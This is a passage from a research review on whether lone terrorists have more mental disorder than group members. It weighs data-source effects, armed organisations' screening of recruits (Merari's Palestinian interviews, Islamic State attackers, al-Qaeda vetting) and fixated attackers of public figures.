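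The review also compares groups drawn from different studies. Corner and Gill applied one procedure to both of their groups, as did Kenyon and colleagues, but in the review the lone actors may come from American news reports and the others from Dutch police files. This matters because closed sources reveal more difficulties. The nine samples based on closed sources or interviews had a pooled rate of 39.1%, against 21.2% for the 28 open-source samples. The odds ratio between the two kinds of source is about 2.4, slightly larger than the one between lone actors and everyone else. Most of the closed-source and interview samples are not lone-actor samples, so these sources raise the "other" rate more than the lone-actor rate.

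The treatment of missing information matters less. Sarma and colleagues counted people whose mental health was unknown as having no difficulty. If the true rates were 60% for lone actors and 20% for group members, the odds ratio would be 6. But if mental health were unknown for half of each group, the recorded rates would be 30% and 10%, and the odds ratio would be 3.9. Counting unknowns this way narrows the gap when information is missing equally often for both groups, and can widen it when more is missing for group members. But Corner and Gill also calculated their rates over everyone in the sample, so missing information can't explain why their odds ratio is so much higher than the review's.

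For these reasons, 2.2 is not a corrected version of 13.49. The studies that measured lone and group actors by the same procedure are a better guide to the difference between them, although they are few and their samples are small. The review is more useful for showing how strongly the data source affects the result.

An earlier review by Gill and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect. According to *Radicalisation in adolescents*, the review covered 28 samples, in which rates of mental health problems ranged from zero to 57%. The pooled rate of confirmed diagnoses was 14.4% overall, 17.0% where researchers had privileged access to police or judicial data, and 9.8% where they used only open sources. Sarma and colleagues add that Gill's team also found higher rates among lone actors than among other terrorists. Gill's team concluded that no particular psychological profile makes a person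 vulnerable to radicalisation, but that lone and group terrorists may be distinct populations.

In both reviews, closed sources gave rates a little under twice as high as open sources did. This shortfall in the open sources is serious, but far smaller than in the worked example, which assumed that they would miss nine in ten disorders among group actors. The shortfall can be worse than average in individual samples, and Corner and Gill's group sample may be one of these. When Sarma and colleagues removed it from their pool of eight samples with data on suspected disorder, the overall rate rose from 23.2% to 29.5%. No other group of attackers in that pool seems to have had such an effect.

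### The quality of the evidence, and one study without a gap

The abstract of the Campbell review states that every study had a high risk of bias, but the detailed ratings show this for 50 of the 51 papers that the reviewers could assess. Their rule was strict, since failing one of ten checklist items was enough for a high-risk rating. Two thirds of the papers failed on missing data because they had not examined whether people whose information was missing differed from the rest. The rating is of little help in deciding which papers to trust because almost all of them received it, but the reviewers' reasons for it are consistent with the concerns about recording.

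The exception was *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders*, in which Duits and colleagues studied jihadist offenders using forensic and judicial files from the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria, Sweden and parts of Germany. *Radicalisation in adolescents* reports that the study found symptoms of mental disorder in 81% of young offenders and 73% of adults, with no significant difference between those who had acted alone and those who had acted in groups. The lack of a significant difference between the two groups fits poorly with the lone-actor hypothesis.

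This is the best evidence against a large gap, though it tests a somewhat different question. The percentages come only from people with a forensic mental health report. If a court asks for a report mainly when a defendant seems troubled, most people with one will have symptoms, however they attacked. Even if an organisation had very few troubled members, the comparison would show little difference, because its untroubled members would rarely have a report. Roughly three quarters of everyone in the comparison had symptoms, which also left limited room for one group to exceed another. Kenyon and colleagues' design is better suited to measuring the gap, since they coded all the attackers from the same kind of assessment.

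### Lone actors and the general population

Lone attackers' rate of mental disorder is unusually high only if it exceeds the rate among people who attack no one. Sarma and colleagues compared their results with those of Steel and colleagues, who pooled surveys of 452,595 people in 82 countries and estimated that 29.2% of people have a mental disorder at some point in their lives. In the terrorist samples, the pooled rate was 17.4% for diagnosed disorders and 28.5% for the broader category of psychological problems, both lower than Steel and colleagues' estimate.

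The lone-actor rate of 36.1% is above the benchmark, but its interval starts at 29.1%, so the true rate could be the same as the general population's. The reviewers considered lone-actor rates broadly in line with expectations. The two figures are difficult to compare, though, because they were collected differently. The lone-actor figure includes looser evidence than a diagnosis, which raises it. It also relies largely on open sources, whereas the surveys used structured questions for everyone and so counted people who had never seen a doctor, which makes the lone-actor figure lower by comparison. No one has measured these two errors well enough to say which is larger.

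Thijssen and colleagues studied 82 people in a Dutch prison's terrorism wings and found an overall rate of diagnosed disorder similar to the general population's, but more schizophrenia and autism than expected. Corner, Gill and Mason found the same two conditions unusually common among lone attackers. A sample can match the general population's overall rate and still contain more people with psychosis, because depression and anxiety make up much of that rate.

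Lone terrorists also don't appear to have more mental health difficulties than people who kill alone for other reasons. The review includes comparisons with non-ideological mass shooters, solo mass murderers and attackers with a private grievance. All three odds ratios were slightly below 1 and compatible with no difference. The explanation for the rate among lone terrorists therefore probably isn't specific to politics.

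The benchmark lets readers split each odds ratio into two factors: how many times higher the lone actors' odds are than the population's, and how many times higher the population's odds are than the group actors'. Multiplied together, the factors give the odds ratio, apart from rounding.

| Comparison | Lone actors above the population | Group or other actors below it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
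| *A False Dichotomy* | 1.1 times | 11.9 times | 13.5 |
| Kenyon and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.7 times | 11.7 |
| Sarma and colleagues | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 |

In Corner and Gill's data, nearly the whole gap between lone and group actors comes from the low rate of mental disorder in groups. Lone actors had about the same rate as the general population, while group actors had almost no disorder. In the British data, the low rate in groups and the high rate among lone actors contribute about equally. The calculation is rough because none of the studies measured disorder the way the population surveys did, and the British definition includes conditions those surveys may not cover. Even so, the gap may be due as much to low recorded rates in groups as to high rates among lone actors.

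Clinical interviews give some indication of whether the low rates are real. French clinicians assessed 15 minors convicted of associating with jihadist terrorists and found far less mental disorder than among 101 other young offenders, with an odds ratio of 0.05. The Northern Ireland study by Lyons and Harbinson also found less disorder among members of armed groups than among people facing charges for non-political crimes. What reporters choose to mention cannot explain either result. But offenders in general have high rates of disorder, so neither comparison shows that disorder is rarer in these groups than in the general population.

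Only one study in the review compared terrorists with their neighbours. It included 160 convicted terrorists in Iraq, a mixture of lone and group actors, and 88 people from the community. The terrorists had higher odds of having had conduct disorder, a pattern of serious misbehaviour in childhood, but the groups did not clearly differ in antisocial personality disorder. These results do not support the idea that terrorists are mentally healthier than the people around them, though they cover only two diagnoses in one country.

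The rate among group attackers is therefore uncertain, but it is probably higher than the 3% in Corner and Gill's data. Kenyon and colleagues' 10% is more credible, and it is still well below the 57% for lone actors in the same assessments. That gap is hard to explain by record-keeping alone. One possible explanation is that organisations turn away people they consider unstable.

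## What armed organisations screen for, and how others come to act alone

An armed organisation's members could have less mental disorder than the people it recruits from for three reasons, and all of them could be true at once. The organisation may turn away applicants it considers unstable (screening), people with a disorder may rarely apply or may soon leave (self-selection), and belonging to the group may improve its members' mental health (group influence).

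### What each explanation predicts

If screening explains why lone and group actors differ in their rates of mental disorder, organisers should be able to describe people they refused, and some lone actors should be rejected applicants. Members should have had a low rate of disorder when they joined. Organisers should be strictest where one unreliable person can do the most damage, as in a secret cell planning a joint attack, and more relaxed in loose groups with little to hide. An organisation can't screen people it never meets, so the attackers it inspires should have about the same rate of disorder as its sympathisers in general.

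Self-selection also predicts a low rate of mental disorder among new members, even if groups reject no one. Lone actors' histories should instead show that they kept their distance from groups, quarrelled with them or drifted away. This is plausible for someone whose symptoms include suspicion of other people, but people without a disorder may also prefer to act alone because they fear informers.

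If group influence explains the gap between members and lone actors, future members and future lone actors should start out alike. Company, routine and a sense of purpose might then protect members, so the gap would open after they join and perhaps close when they leave. But group life may also involve killing, hiding and prison, which could harm members and narrow the gap.

Most of the studies so far counted any disorder over a lifetime, which can't show whether the disorder came before, during or after membership. *Empirical Exploration into the Discrepancy of Mental Disorder across Group-Actor Terrorists*, a 2016 conference paper, proposed a better test, combining data on lone actors with two datasets on group actors, one drawn from autobiographies, to examine early life, selection effects, roles within the group, joining, leaving and sources of stress. Autobiographies are selective, but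 they place events in order.

### What Palestinian organisers said they refused

The most detailed evidence on screening comes from interviews that the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and his colleagues carried out between 2002 and 2005, during the second Palestinian intifada, or uprising. *Making Palestinian "Martyrdom Operations"/"Suicide Attacks"* (Merari, Fighel and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 14 organisers of suicide attacks and 15 people who had agreed to carry one out but were still alive. The organisers belonged to Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah, and together had prepared 52 completed or attempted attacks. A bomber whom an organisation sends out alone is a solo actor, so the interviews are also relevant to why solo actors fell between lone and group actors in Corner, Gill and Mason's study.

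Most of the organisers said they would not take people who were mentally unstable, people who wanted to die for personal reasons, or criminals. Five would not take anyone who hesitated, and three would not take women. Almost all refused a family's only son and anyone whose family had already lost someone in the conflict, and half said they would refuse a family's main earner. Mental instability was therefore one of several grounds for refusal. Some of the others concerned reliability, and some protected the organisation's reputation among the families it depended on.

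The interviews include one actual case of an organiser rejecting a recruit. A Fatah organiser, whom the paper calls Amjad, found a young man who agreed to carry out an attack and then asked for time to think. That night the man telephoned to withdraw. He rang again a few hours later to say he would do it after all, once his sick mother had recovered. Amjad decided the man was unreliable and broke off contact. Nothing in the account indicates that the young man had a mental disorder.

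The organisers' accounts of their recruits often conflict with the court records. Most insisted that every recruit had volunteered. Merari's team examined the indictments and verdicts of 61 recruits, and in 46% of the 35 cases where the method of recruitment was clear, the organisation had approached the recruit. The organisers also said that hesitation was rare or unknown, but 36% of the 61 abandoned the mission, and two thirds of the 15 interviewed said they had hesitated. Merari and colleagues suspect that the organisers didn't want to look like manipulators of naive young people. The organisers would have had the same motive for denying that they used mentally unstable people.

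Organisers also usually met a recruit only two or three times, and they were not clinicians. They would probably have noticed someone visibly psychotic, but could easily have missed someone quietly depressed.

### The psychological tests

Merari also had the 15 would-be bombers tested, and compared them with 12 militants imprisoned for offences unrelated to suicide attacks. He matched the groups on age, education, marital status, organisation and time in jail. The tests were a shortened personality questionnaire, a drawing test, and a test in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. An Arabic-speaking clinical psychologist also interviewed the participants. *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2010), a review of Merari's book *Driven to Death*, describes the results. The numbers of people in brackets below are calculated from the published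 percentages.

| | 15 would-be bombers | 12 other militants |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant-dependent personality | 60% (9) | 17% (2) |
| Depressive symptoms | 53% (8) | 8% (1) |
| Suicidal tendencies | 40% (6) | 0% (0) |
| Impulsive-unstable tendencies | 27% (4) | 67% (8) |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 0% (0) | 25% (3) |

Someone with an avoidant-dependent personality dreads criticism and embarrassment, and leaves decisions to other people. Psychopathic tendencies include callousness and a disregard for others.

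With so few people, some of these differences could be due to chance. An exact test on the counts gives p = 0.02 for both depressive symptoms and suicidal tendencies, and 0.047 for avoidant-dependent personality. One more avoidant-dependent diagnosis among the 12 other militants would raise that p-value to 0.12. The evidence for differences in impulsive-unstable and psychopathic tendencies is even weaker, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.08.

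Even so, these organisations seem to have accepted several kinds of troubled people, with passive and depressed recruits more likely to become suicide bombers. Six of the 15 would-be bombers had suicidal tendencies, although most organisers claimed to reject such recruits. Eight of the 12 other militants were impulsive or unstable. Merari's team also tested the organisers, who scored higher than the would-be bombers on ego strength (roughly, the ability to cope under pressure), impulsivity and emotional instability.

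Recruiters could have produced this pattern without looking for such people. If they ask many people, those who can't refuse will be overrepresented among those who accept. One of the 15, called Salah in the interview paper, at first refused a suicide mission because he did not want to die. His recruiter met him every day, flattered him with attention and introduced him to senior figures, until he found it too hard to refuse. The tests showed that he had a dependent personality. Majed, who was 18 and about to study abroad, agreed because he "did not know how to say no" to a commander he knew slightly. He hoped to leave before anyone called on him.

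This kind of pressure brought in less reliable recruits. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, 56% of recruits approached by an organisation dropped out, compared with 16% of those who volunteered. The organisers Merari studied could not simply rely on volunteers, because they often had trouble finding anyone at all. How strictly a group can screen depends partly on how many people want to join.

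### Objections to Merari's findings

McCauley and Moskalenko consider the test results both the most interesting and the weakest material in the book. They say readers might want to know the criteria behind the diagnoses. A personality disorder requires traits that seriously interfere with someone's life or cause distress, but none of the would-be bombers had ever sought psychological help. Nobody knows how common the avoidant-dependent combination is among people who attack no one. McCauley and Moskalenko also question how well the diagnosis fits the behaviour. A person with both sets of traits would be passive and afraid to assert an opinion, but about half the bombers had volunteered, and some had pressed the organisation to send them.

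Merari had earlier reached a different conclusion. New Scientist (2004) reports that he once believed suicide bombers were simply suicidal, but then studied the backgrounds of every suicide bomber in the Middle East since 1983 and found that most had none of the usual risk factors, such as a mood disorder, schizophrenia, substance abuse or an earlier suicide attempt. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the would-be bombers in the later tests also had no suicidal tendencies, and a clinical interview can reveal depression missing from a published biography.

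In *Are Suicide Bombers Suicidal?*, the sociologists Araj and Brym (2012) made a more thorough challenge. They questioned whether Merari's sample was representative and argued that the interviewers and the setting might have influenced the results. They interviewed close relatives and friends of a 25% random sample of the Palestinian suicide bombers who had carried out attacks between 2000 and 2005. They concluded that this evidence contradicted Merari's, and that researchers should look for the political and social roots of suicide attacks instead of the psychology of the bombers. Merari published a reply, which Araj and Brym (2012) answered in *Suicidality and Suicide Bombing Revisited*.

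Much of the disagreement depends on which people each side studied and who described them. Merari could test only people who had survived because they were caught, failed or backed out. Hesitant and dependent people are probably overrepresented among them. Matching on time in jail controls for the general effect of prison on mood, but not for the effect of failing at something their community regards as heroic.

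Another of Merari's studies supports the concern about representativeness. He interviewed the families of 36 bombers, 27 of whom (75%) had been active in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad before their attack. Only eight of the 15 survivors (53%) had belonged to the organisation that recruited them. The bombers who died may have been more committed than the people Merari tested, although the samples are too small to rule out chance.

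Araj and Brym's evidence has a different weakness, because their informants were parents and friends, who don't always recognise depression. Families who take pride in a son's death also have reason to remember him as determined, and most of the parents Merari interviewed were both sad and proud. Random sampling removes the bias towards survivors, but a relative is still a worse judge of symptoms than a psychologist who has met the person.

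Neither study used clinical records from before recruitment, which would have been the best way to settle the matter. Merari's results are too uncertain to show how common depression was among Palestinian bombers, but they are better evidence that these organisations accepted some people with serious psychological difficulties and gave them a particular role.

### Directed and inspired attackers of the Islamic State

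The Islamic State's attacks in the West allow a more direct comparison between people an organisation chose and people it did not. In the preliminary count of 76 attackers from 2014 to 2016, psychological instability was reported for 21 of the 61 whom the organisation had not directed (34.4%), and for none of the 15 directed attackers, whom it had recruited in person and assigned an attack. Fourteen of those 15 took part in the attacks in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016.

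The rate of instability among the undirected attackers is close to the general population's, while the rate among the directed attackers is far below it, as we would expect if the Islamic State screened the people it directed. If each directed attacker had independently had a 34.4% chance of instability, the probability of finding none in 15 would be about 0.2%. But the cases were not independent, because most of the 15 came from one network, so the Islamic State may have made only a few separate choices about whom to use.

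Less thorough reporting on group attackers could also explain the difference. If directed and undirected attackers had the same true rate of instability, but journalists found only half of the cases among the directed ones, the probability of finding none in 15 would be about 6%. If they found only a quarter, it would be 26%. Reporting would have to be very uneven to explain the whole result, and journalists seem unlikely to have ignored a Paris attacker's psychiatric treatment. But they may well have missed a few cases, and even two or three among the 15 would remove much of the difference.

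The count probably also widened the gap because it included anyone whom the Islamic State had possibly influenced, even if nobody had confirmed that the person believed in its cause. Some of these people may have shouted a religious phrase only because it is associated with attacks. A disturbed person with little connection to the Islamic State could therefore be counted as an undirected attacker, which raises the rate of instability in that group. This does not raise the rate among directed attackers, who had to be recruited to be counted as such.

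If the Islamic State did select its directed attackers for stability, it may have done so only after they joined. In Weenink's first sample of Dutch jihadists who had travelled or tried to travel to Syria, about a quarter had a diagnosed disorder or signs of undiagnosed problems. Some of the sample never arrived, so the figure doesn't show how many such people the organisation accepted. Commanders could have let them in and still left them out when choosing a team for Europe. That would resemble the Palestinian groups, where people with different traits had different roles, except that a joint attack requires people who can depend on one another.

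The Islamic State was apparently less selective about people it did not have to trust. Mohammad Daleel, who attacked Ansbach alone, had reportedly attempted suicide twice, and a trauma therapist who treated him had warned that he might try again in a "spectacular" way. A suspected Islamic State handler nevertheless sent him detailed instructions. The handler may not have known this history, and some observers thought Daleel had exaggerated his problems to avoid deportation. He does not appear in the count as a directed attacker, because that category required recruitment in person.

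A senior officer in London's Metropolitan Police said that the Islamic State was actively trying to recruit people with mental health issues, among others. This was an official's assessment and doesn't establish the organisation's policy, but the organisation would have had an understandable incentive. A distant sympathiser who fails does it little harm and knows too little to betray it, while an unreliable member of a cell can expose everyone else in the cell.

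The evidence on the Islamic State's attackers is therefore consistent with the screening explanation but does not confirm it. It includes no documented case of the organisation rejecting someone as unstable, and uneven reporting and the loose definition of an undirected attacker could each explain part of the gap.

### White supremacist groups in the United States

Some organisations seem to knowingly accept people with mental health difficulties. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, members of white supremacist movements have disproportionately high rates of mental health problems. CREST's reading list includes Bubolz and Simi's *The Problem of Overgeneralization* (2019), on violent white supremacists in the United States. The title refers to applying the claim that terrorists are psychologically normal to every kind of movement.

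CREST adds that some research suggests these groups may accept people with mental disorders because of their capacity for violence. Most people with a disorder are not violent, but a group's belief that they are would still affect whom it admits. A group that values fighting and has few secrets to protect may welcome an aggressive recruit whom a clandestine cell would regard as a danger. CREST notes that researchers know little about how recruiters treat people with mental health problems.

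The American far right is a particularly difficult case for the screening explanation because Gruenewald and colleagues found one of the clearest gaps there. If white supremacist groups commonly accept people with such problems, rejection probably did not produce most of it.

Part of the answer may be that the researchers counted different things. CREST defines mental health problems broadly enough to include autism and learning difficulties, and some of the studies it draws on count suicidal thoughts or self-harm as signs of disturbance. Gruenewald and colleagues searched open sources for a reported history of mental illness. Many group members could have had problems that fit CREST's definition without anyone reporting an illness.

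Another possibility is that the members who kill as part of a group differ from the rest of the movement. A group might accept a troubled recruit for street fights but leave him out of a planned killing, as the Islamic State may have done with its fighters. The same gap could arise if people with more severe disorders found it harder to stay in the group. To choose between these possibilities, researchers would need data on ordinary members and killers from the same groups, collected by the same method.

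### How lone attackers came to be alone

Some people act alone because there is no group nearby to join. Merari and colleagues report that of 2,937 suicide bombers worldwide between 1981 and 2008, only a few acted entirely on their own. In the Palestinian territories, anyone who wanted to carry out an attack could usually find a member of an armed organisation. Eight of the 15 would-be bombers studied had volunteered. Three of those eight had no previous affiliation and approached someone they knew from their neighbourhood or workplace. Another participant said he joined Hamas by chance, because its representative reached him before Fatah's did.

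People like these might have become lone actors in a country without such an organisation. Much of the evidence on lone attackers comes from North America and Western Europe, where far fewer people know a member of an armed group. Comparing those attackers with members of organisations such as the Provisional IRA therefore partly compares places where joining was difficult with places where it was easy.

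The authorities can also prevent someone from joining. Adel Kermiche, one of the two men who killed the priest in Normandy, had tried twice to reach Syria the year before and been jailed. He had a psychiatric history, but he didn't join the Islamic State in person because the authorities stopped him.

Most lone actors have dealings with other extremists, even without belonging to an organisation. Drawing on a three-year research project, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues argue in *End of the Lone Wolf* (2019) that ties to radical circles, online or in person, are critical to how lone actors acquire and maintain both the motive and the ability to attack. They therefore consider the image of the isolated "lone wolf" misleading. If they are right, the difference between lone and group actors lies less in whether they knew other extremists than in why lone actors' relationships did not lead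 to a joint attack.

*Peripheral and Embedded* (Lindekilde, Malthaner and O'Connor, 2019) classifies lone attackers by their relationships within a radical milieu. Embedded attackers had close ties to other extremists. Peripheral attackers had weaker or more troubled ties, and some had tried and failed to join a group. Acting alone can be a choice for an embedded attacker, while a peripheral attacker may have had no one willing to take part.

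If screening or self-selection explains the gap, disorder should be more common among peripheral attackers than among embedded ones. Corner, Gill and Mason's categories allow only a rough test of this. Their lone actors had no ties to a violent extremist group. Their solo actors had either acted on instructions or acted on their own initiative after earlier contact with a group or radical circle that supported them. Disorder was about twice as common among the lone actors, but this could be because symptoms prevented some people from forming ties, because supportive relationships protected others from becoming ill, or both.

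A documented rejection would be more informative, but only if the reason for it was known, because armed groups reject people for many reasons unrelated to mental health. Sheikh Abu Ubaydah Abdallah al-Adam, who was responsible for al-Qaeda's intelligence and security operations until his death, described its vetting in *The Terrorism Industry*, a course for members. He said recruiters should first check whether a candidate has the traits the group needs, and go no further if he lacks them. They should then look into his past, including any political or criminal activity and anything the authorities could use to blackmail him. The stated purpose was to keep out spies.

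A person with a disorder could easily fail such a check without anyone considering his mental health. He might have a criminal record connected to his illness, or a past that made him vulnerable to blackmail. An eager stranger with no one to vouch for him can also look like an informer. Samir, one of Merari's would-be bombers, had to beg for a mission because his contact in Palestinian Islamic Jihad did not believe he was serious. Al-Adam's rules could lower the rate of disorder in an organisation even if its recruiters had no view on disorder.

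Researchers who start from attacks will also miss most rejected applicants, because someone who was turned away and then went home or joined another group never enters a dataset of lone attackers. A few well-documented rejections among lone attackers would show that rejection can precede an attack, but not how often it leads to one.

### The evidence for each explanation

Screening has the most direct evidence, because some of the people who screened recruits described what they were looking for. The organisers in Merari's study named mental instability as a reason for refusal, and al-Adam's course shows that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted systematic vetting. But the organisers' accounts of their own recruitment were unreliable, al-Adam described what recruiters should do, and the one refusal that Merari's team recounts in detail was for indecision.

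The evidence for self-selection is less direct and consists mainly of the histories of peripheral attackers. It is often impossible to tell whether such a person avoided a group or the group avoided him. Someone may stop attending meetings because he is suspicious of the other members, or because they have made clear that they don't want him there. A researcher relying on news reports would probably describe both cases as drifting away.

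Group influence is the explanation with the least evidence. CREST reports that mild depression may go with greater support for radical views, but that holding such views may also protect people from more severe depression. Lone actors can hold the same views, so this protective effect would explain the gap between them and group members only if membership strengthened it.

Evidence from Northern Ireland hints that the benefits of membership may not last. Lyons and Harbinson found relatively little mental disorder among group actors facing prosecution, whereas CREST reports extensive mental health problems among former paramilitary prisoners. Perhaps comradeship protected members while it lasted, but years of violence and imprisonment explain the former prisoners' problems at least as well. The studies also involved different people, so they can't show that anyone's health changed.

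Group influence is unlikely to explain much about the personalities of Merari's would-be bombers. Seven of the 15 had no affiliation before they volunteered or a recruiter approached them, and most recruits had only a few meetings before their mission. National Institute of Justice material on suicide terrorism describes Merari as emphasising the group's power over the individual. That fits with recruiters talking hesitant people into an attack, but a few meetings are unlikely to have given anyone a lasting dependent personality.

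Direct evidence that organisations screen people does not show that screening produced the gap. Organisers appear to care mainly about whether a person is reliable and suited to a particular task, and some will accept a vulnerable recruit when they are short of volunteers or have little to lose. Nobody has published a count of how many people with and without a disorder apply to armed groups, and how many of each are refused. Until someone does, researchers can only use a model to estimate how much of the gap screening explains.

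## Grievance and fixation: people who attack public figures

Lone attackers may also differ from group members in how far a grievance has taken over their lives. Much of the research on this concerns people who attack politicians, royalty and celebrities. Public figures receive many angry or strange letters, and the police who protect them want to know which few senders might turn up armed.

### From grievance to fixation

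*The role of mental disorder in attacks on European politicians 1990–2004* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) includes the case of a Swiss salesman with a complaint against a transport official in the canton of Zug. He pursued it through letters, leaflets and court cases. In September 2001 he attacked the regional assembly and killed 14 people and then himself, but the official was unhurt.

Anyone with a complaint might write letters or file a lawsuit. James and colleagues call people fixated when they pursue a personal agenda alone, to an obsessive and irrational degree, and at the expense of other priorities, common sense and self-interest. A few fixated people lose their sense of proportion so completely that killing seems justified to them. The man who attacked the British MP Nigel Jones in January 2000, killing Jones's aide, had been writing letters to various people for years and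 had visited Jones 50 times. He was psychotic at the time of the attack but had no earlier diagnosis. The vast majority of people with delusions about public figures, however, never act on them.

James and colleagues distinguish fixation from strong political commitment by what the cause is about and who shares it. Intensity alone can't separate the two, since a campaigner may also give up evenings, money and friendships for a cause. Political extremists hold ideas that others share and can follow, and they usually develop them in a group on the fringes of politics. Terrorists carry out their group's strategy. A fixated person's cause is his own, and he has never belonged to a group of like-minded people.

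Extreme opinions also predict violence poorly. McCauley and Moskalenko (2013), in *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists*, cite a July 2005 poll in which 5% of 500 British Muslims said further suicide attacks in Britain would be justified. That share of all British Muslim adults would be about 50,000 people, but police had made only several hundred terrorism-related arrests since September 2001.

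Attackers often don't fit clearly into one category. The man who shot at the French president Jacques Chirac in 2002 was known for neo-Nazi violence and had posted a warning on a right-wing website. The killer of the Dutch party leader Pim Fortuyn worked for an environmental organisation and had a personality disorder but no psychosis. James and colleagues coded both as fixated, though another team might have called them political extremists. Reclassifying these two would lower the share of fixated attackers in the sample from 54% to 46%.

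### The Exceptional Case Study Project

The US Secret Service, which protects the president, produced the largest study of such attackers. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the study began after four incidents that the agency had not publicised. Two led to convictions and two to confinement in psychiatric facilities. The agency's leaders realised that they knew little about how such people behaved. Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, set out to study everyone known to have attacked a prominent American since 1949, or to have approached one intending to.

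*Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) covers 83 people who attacked, or set out to attack, public figures in 74 incidents. Fein and Vossekuil used investigative, court and clinical records and interviewed more than 20 of the 83. Only 34 of the cases were attacks or assassinations. In the others, someone stopped the person or the person turned back.

Fein and Vossekuil found no psychological profile that fitted assassins in general, but they found that attackers usually decided to attack through a process that an investigator could follow. Attackers planned 80% of the attacks, often weeks or months ahead, and 44% of the subjects had previously shown an interest in assassination. Some wanted fame, revenge for a wrong or attention for a problem. Others hoped to save the country or to win the love of the person they approached.

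Political motives were rare. Fein and Vossekuil, quoted by the politics site Good Authority, name Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert Kennedy in 1968, as the only person acting alone whose motive might have been mainly political. Even his motive may have been mixed, because he reportedly boasted of having become famous in a single day.

Fein and Vossekuil concluded that focusing on mental illness might not help to prevent assassinations. They reasoned that a severe mental illness would prevent someone from planning an attack. Some terrorism researchers shared this assumption, which Corner and Gill later tested. Fein and Vossekuil advised protectors to look for behaviour that suggested someone was moving towards an attack.

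### How often attackers were psychotic

James and colleagues doubted this conclusion and tested it on attacks in Western Europe. They searched news reports in several languages, contacted security agencies and obtained court documents where they could. They found 24 attacks on elected politicians between 1990 and 2004, excluding those with eggs or stink bombs. They had psychiatric assessments for 12 of the attackers and relied on public records for the rest.

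Between eight and ten of the 24 attackers were psychotic, depending on the standard of evidence. The researchers classed 13 as fixated, and all 13 had a mental disorder. None of the politically motivated attackers was known to have one. People in the fixated group carried out all five fatal attacks, which killed 25 people.

These numbers probably overstate the link between fixation and psychosis, because the two judgements were not independent. For example, one attacker in the sample believed in underground killing factories. Such a belief is evidence of psychosis, but it also makes his cause look unique to him, so it could place him in both categories.

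*Attacks on the British Royal Family* (James, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) and *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016) also found high rates of psychosis.

| Targets | Cases with data | Psychotic or delusional at the time |
|---|---|---|
| European politicians | 24 | 8 to 10 (33–42%) |
| British royal family | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| American public figures | 39 | 14 (36%) |

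The American study covered 58 attackers, but the sources described the mental state of only 39. If none of the other 19 was delusional, the rate of delusion falls to 24%, still well above the rate of schizophrenia in the general population. Hoffmann, Meloy and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks on German public figures, 1968-2004*, likewise found severe mental illness in a large proportion of the 14 attackers they studied.

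James and colleagues argue that Fein and Vossekuil found less mental illness partly because they used a standard closer to a legal test of insanity than a clinical one. Someone who believes that killing factories exist can still choose a target and travel to a rally, and so count as rational by the legal standard. The planning also differed. In Europe it usually took days, and at least five attacks seem to have been spontaneous. The man who killed the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh had come across her by chance 14 minutes before he attacked her.

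Both teams found that attackers had often drawn attention to themselves beforehand. In the American project, 77% had spoken or written about their target. In Europe, 11 of the 24 had shown some warning behaviour, often bizarre or threatening letters. But James and colleagues found no case in either study in which the attacker had directly threatened to kill the person he later attacked. They see a disordered letter as a reason to offer the writer psychiatric care, even if it contains no threat. Most such people would never attack anyone, but they need treatment anyway because their delusions are ruining their lives.

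British authorities put this idea into practice with the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which was based on the work of James and colleagues' research group. James and colleagues did their analysis for a Home Office consultation. *Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*, a paper on the unit's methods, describes psychiatry as central to dealing with threats from fixated people. Queensland in Australia later set up a similar centre, where police and health services can share information that medical confidentiality would normally protect.

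### Personal quests for justice

Many people who attacked public figures wanted redress for something that had happened to them. In 1997 Carl Drega killed Vickie Bunnell, an American judge who had ruled against him years earlier in a property tax dispute. He had repeatedly stood outside her office shouting obscenities and threats. He also killed two police officers and a bystander that day.

Drega is one of the 58 attackers Meloy and Amman studied, whose targets included politicians, judges, athletes and musicians. The researchers could establish a motive for 43. Ten were dissatisfied with a court or another part of government, and nine were retaliating for something specific. An attacker could have several motives, so these two groups may overlap, and at most 19 of the 43 (44%) belonged to either. Only four had a terrorist agenda, and one wanted fame.

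James and colleagues sorted the European attackers they studied by the motives Fein and Vossekuil had proposed. Eight wanted to publicise a problem, four to save their country, three to avenge a wrong and two to become famous, again with some overlap. Seven seemed merely angry. Nine of the 24 had a coherent political commitment, a much larger share than in either American study, partly because all the European targets were politicians.

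These samples therefore overlap only partly with political violence. Meloy and Amman's sample includes seven attacks that were incidental to another crime, and a beating that followed an argument between two athletes about signing bonuses. Studies of lone terrorists are a better guide to how grievances work when the attacker also has a cause.

### Grievances and stress among lone terrorists

In 2019 the FBI published a study of 52 lone terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. The attackers acted without direction from a terrorist organisation. The security news site HSToday reports that the attacks killed 258 people and injured 982.

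According to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*, nearly 70% of the attackers had one primary grievance, though that alone does not mean they were fixated on it. Almost all (96%) had produced writing or videos for other people to see, and in a quarter of cases someone else knew about the planning or preparation.

All 52 lone attackers the FBI studied were men, but John Wyman, who led the unit responsible for the study, said there was no single demographic profile and no checklist that could show whether someone was a threat (UPI, 2019).

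Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, asked whether lone terrorists differ from people who commit mass murder alone. They compared 68 American lone-actor terrorists with 115 solo mass murderers who had each killed at least four people. Using open sources, they recorded which stresses each person had faced before the attack, then used cluster analysis to group people with similar patterns. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

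| Reported before the attack | Low stress (83 people) | High stress, social (67) | High stress, interpersonal (33) | All 183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent stressful event | 28% | 81% | 55% | 52% |
| Problems in relationships | 24% | 60% | 94% | 50% |
| Financial problems | 25% | 54% | 39% | 38% |
| Recent job loss | 15% | 58% | 46% | 36% |
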